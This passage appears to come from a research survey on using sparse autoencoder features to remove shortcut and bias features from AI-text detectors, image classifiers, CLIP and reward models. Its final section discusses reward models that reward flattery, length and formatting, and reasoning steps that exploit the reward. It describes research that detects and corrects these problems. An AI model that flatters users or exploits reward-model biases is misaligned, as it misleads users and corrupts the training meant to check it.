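| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "See" as a pointer to another place | 42,744 | 755 |
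| A closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

The first row shows a formatting cue, even though the researchers had given every review the same bold headings, whoever wrote it, to make formatting less useful to the detectors. A simple count of punctuation marks by class would probably have revealed this cue too.

Kantamneni and colleagues recommend removing all formatting features from such detectors. Dugan and colleagues are less sure. They argue that if a language model formats its text in an unusual way in every context, there is a good case for letting a detector use it. The double colons may be formatting of this kind, or a by-product of how somebody generated this dataset. Determining which requires evidence from outside the dataset, which labels and attribution scores can't provide.

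The researchers found that detectors trained on Llama's reviews generally did worse on reviews from Qwen, Claude and Gemini than detectors trained on GPT-4o's reviews. One could ablate the formatting features and see whether accuracy on those three models' reviews improves. The main experiments produce the list of features and an interface for reading it, but they don't include judging the features or ablating them.

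The rewriting test, which removed one feature at a time, is evidence that the listed features are faithful. Rewrites guided by the whole list also changed far more predictions than rewrites guided by general instructions to sound human, which suggests that the list doesn't omit much. Guided rewriting worked poorly for one detector whose evidence was spread over about 150 features, many more than the prompt could mention.

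In the lists from the general collection, the top features for the unmodified model with public SAEs concerned HTML attributes and software licences. Dugan and colleagues suspect that this detector recognises kinds of document more than styles of writing. Yet it generalised better than the fine-tuned detector, whose features a judge might find less suspicious. This may be because the training and test collections share sources such as Wikipedia and arXiv, so a shortcut based on the kind of document could still work on the supposedly new texts.

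### Image classifiers

In work on images, researchers usually interpret features using labels or statistics instead of having a person read them. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin tumours and on the Waterbirds dataset. In the skin data, half of the benign tumours appear with a coloured bandage, compared with 0.5 percent of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn that bandages mean "benign".

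They trained an SAE on the network's second-to-last layer. Using a small set of images labeled for the shortcut (the bandage or background), they correlated each feature's strength with the shortcut's presence. They then set the 1 percent of features with the highest correlations to zero and passed the reconstructed activation to the unchanged head. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The baseline is either Deep Feature Reweighting or training on equal-sized samples from each group, whichever did better.

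| Network and data | Original | SAE, 25 labels per group | Best rival, 25 labels | SAE, 200 labels | Best rival, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin | 33.5 | 74.9 | 27.7 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| AlexNet, skin | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| ResNet50, birds | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| AlexNet, birds | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 72.1 |

The SAE method is best when labels are scarce and the network is ResNet50. On AlexNet, an older and weaker network, competing methods outperform it once they have enough labels, and on Waterbirds they do so even with 25 labels per group. The SAE probably separates the shortcut less cleanly in AlexNet.

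Labels from one class were often enough. With only benign tumours, half of them with bandages, worst-group accuracy on ResNet50 was 74.3 percent. This is probably because all those images have the same diagnosis, so a feature's correlation with the bandage can't come from the diagnosis. The equivalent for the biographies would be a few nurses of both sexes, which the ambiguous set doesn't contain.

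CLIP needs no trained head because it classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a landbird". *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) introduces a method for such models called DIAL, and a version called DIAL+ that looks for spurious features without anyone naming them. DIAL+ selects images that lie far from the typical image of their predicted class or whose predicted class differs from that of their nearest neighbours. It then counts how often ablating each feature changes the prediction for those images, and projects the features with the highest counts out of the embeddings.

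On the skin images, DIAL+ raised worst-group accuracy from 42.2 to 65.5 percent, and accuracy reached 68.4 percent when the researchers named the spurious concept. On Waterbirds, DIAL+ raised it from 31.9 to 69.2 percent with a larger CLIP model but only from 41.4 to 42.3 percent with a smaller one. Because nobody judges relevance in this procedure, a feature that often decides doubtful cases counts as spurious even if it represents the bird. The method also depends on unlabelled images that conflict with the shortcut, so it would find nothing in the ambiguous biographies.

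Guimard and colleagues work on CLIP's text side. In one test, they trained a classifier to recognise 100 professions from prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor", with every profession and gender equally common. They then used a second classifier to predict gender from the first one's outputs. It was right 92 percent of the time when the profession classifier used the embeddings of the smaller CLIP model, and 80 percent when it used SAE features. For the larger model, the figures were 85 and 75 percent. SAE features separate gender from profession better than ordinary embeddings do, but far from completely.

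Their method dims or strengthens features instead of switching them off. It multiplies each feature's strength by

$$M = (1 + S_{\text{concept}} - S_{\text{bias}})^2$$

and moves dimmed features towards a neutral value. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how unusually active the feature is for the query and for the bias. A feature with a content score of 0.3 and a bias score of 0.9 keeps $0.4^2 = 16$ percent of its strength. One with 0.9 and 0.4 grows to 225 percent. For mixed features, such as one for women in nursing, this gives a judge more choice than keeping or deleting.

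A second version needs no description of the bias. It uses $M = S_{\text{concept}}^2$, which dims everything that isn't specific to the query, much like a judge who removes every doubtful feature. The researchers searched a set of face photographs with stereotyped queries such as "a photo of a criminal" and measured how unbalanced the results were, with 0 as perfect balance. On the smaller CLIP model, gender imbalance fell from 0.139 to 0.097 with the first version and to 0.087 with the second. On the larger model, the first version lowered it from 0.114 to 0.097, but the second raised it to 0.122. Projecting out a gender direction lowered the imbalance to 0.034 on the larger model but raised it to 0.335 on the smaller one, so neither approach is reliably better.

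### Reward models: pleasing the rater or being right

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Raters like correct answers, but they also like answers that are long, confident, neatly formatted or flattering. As Marks and colleagues warned, the pairs resemble an ambiguous set when the pleasing answer is also the correct one.

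SHIFT should be technically easy to adapt. Many reward models apply a linear head with weights $w$ to an activation. If an SAE covers that activation, the difference in reward between a preferred answer $x^+$ and a rejected answer $x^-$ is exactly

$$r(x^+) - r(x^-) = \sum_i \big(f_i(x^+) - f_i(x^-)\big)(w \cdot v_i) + w \cdot \big(\epsilon(x^+) - \epsilon(x^-)\big).$$

The constants cancel, so ablating a feature that is equally active in both answers can't change which one wins. The wrong constant probably caused much of the damage to the ablated Gemma classifier, but it would not matter here.

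Most existing work starts from a known bias. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) addressed reward models' preference for Markdown formatting. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and strip the formatting from a copy of each, then looked for features that were consistently much more active on the formatted versions. Setting the top ten features to zero raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on test pairs where style favours the worse answer. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3.

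Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, cover several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They train an SAE-like network on the differences between preferred and rejected answers and reserve one feature for each attribute. Rewritten answers, such as lengthened and shortened versions, teach each feature its meaning. They then find the direction $C_a$ in which activations vary with attribute $a$, and edit the head:

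$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a + \epsilon_0}\,C_a,$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At $\lambda = 1$, the head has practically no weight left along $C_a$. For each new dataset, the method picks the attributes that most affect the scores, without knowing which answers people preferred.

Across five reward models, accuracy on pairs where style conflicts with human preference rose by an average of 18.0 points. One model went from 20.3 to 56.1 percent. Its original score was far below the 50 percent expected by chance, so it had mostly been following style. The method chooses $\lambda$ so that agreement with held-out human preferences falls by no more than a set amount. This safeguard is sensible for length, but for sycophancy it could work against the purpose. If the raters rewarded flattery, a thorough edit would reduce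 agreement with their preferences.

Other studies automate the choice of features. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trains SAEs on a reward model and selects features whose activity differs between normal reasoning steps and steps that exploit the reward. *SAFER* (2025) rates features for their relevance to safety and keeps those with the top rating. *SparseRM* (2025) uses SAE features to build a new reward model instead of correcting an existing one. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does the same, and a person can trace its model's scores back to a small number of features.

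*IR³* (2026) may come closest to SHIFT in overall approach. It splits an estimated reward into a clean part and a part that rewards exploits, then fine-tunes the language model with the second part removed or penalised. This repairs the language model that learns from the reward but does not change the features inside the original reward model.

We know of no study in which people list the features behind a reward model's scores, reject those that merely please the rater, ablate them, and check whether the model then scores correct answers above incorrect ones. Hua proposed nearly this experiment in 2025. The literature is growing quickly, so such a study may exist.

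Simpler methods are already available for removing named biases from reward models without an SAE. *One Bias After Another* (2026) corrects reward models with linear probes. On school maths problems, its correction for length reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007 across five models. The highest-scoring of 64 answers was then correct 62.8 percent of the time, up from 62.1. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes biases in words, rewrites rejected answers so that they show these biases, and retrains the reward model to keep rejecting the rewritten answers.

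All these corrections are easiest when somebody can change the attribute that pleases the rater without changing the content. For example, removing Markdown from an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct. Pairs that separate "correct" from "convincing to this rater" are much harder to write when the rater can't answer the question, because the writer has to know the correct answer. SHIFT wouldn't need such pairs to choose its features, so the case for using it is stronger here than for formatting or length.

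The practical obstacle is getting an SAE that reconstructs the model's activations well. Sun and colleagues used public SAEs trained on the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B. These reconstructed the reward models' activations well up to layer 9 and badly after that, presumably because training on preferences had changed the later layers. Even in those early layers, replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points with no features removed. Early layers are enough for studying Markdown, but a feature for agreeing with the user's mistaken belief would more likely be in the later layers, which would need new SAEs.

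The features themselves may also be misleading. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on high-reward and low-reward reasoning and found that the two differed mainly in whether the text had the form of a finished solution. A judge might also immediately approve a feature labelled "states that the answer is correct", although it could be active on true and false statements alike. The judge could check for this by testing the feature on questions that experts can answer but ordinary raters usually get wrong.
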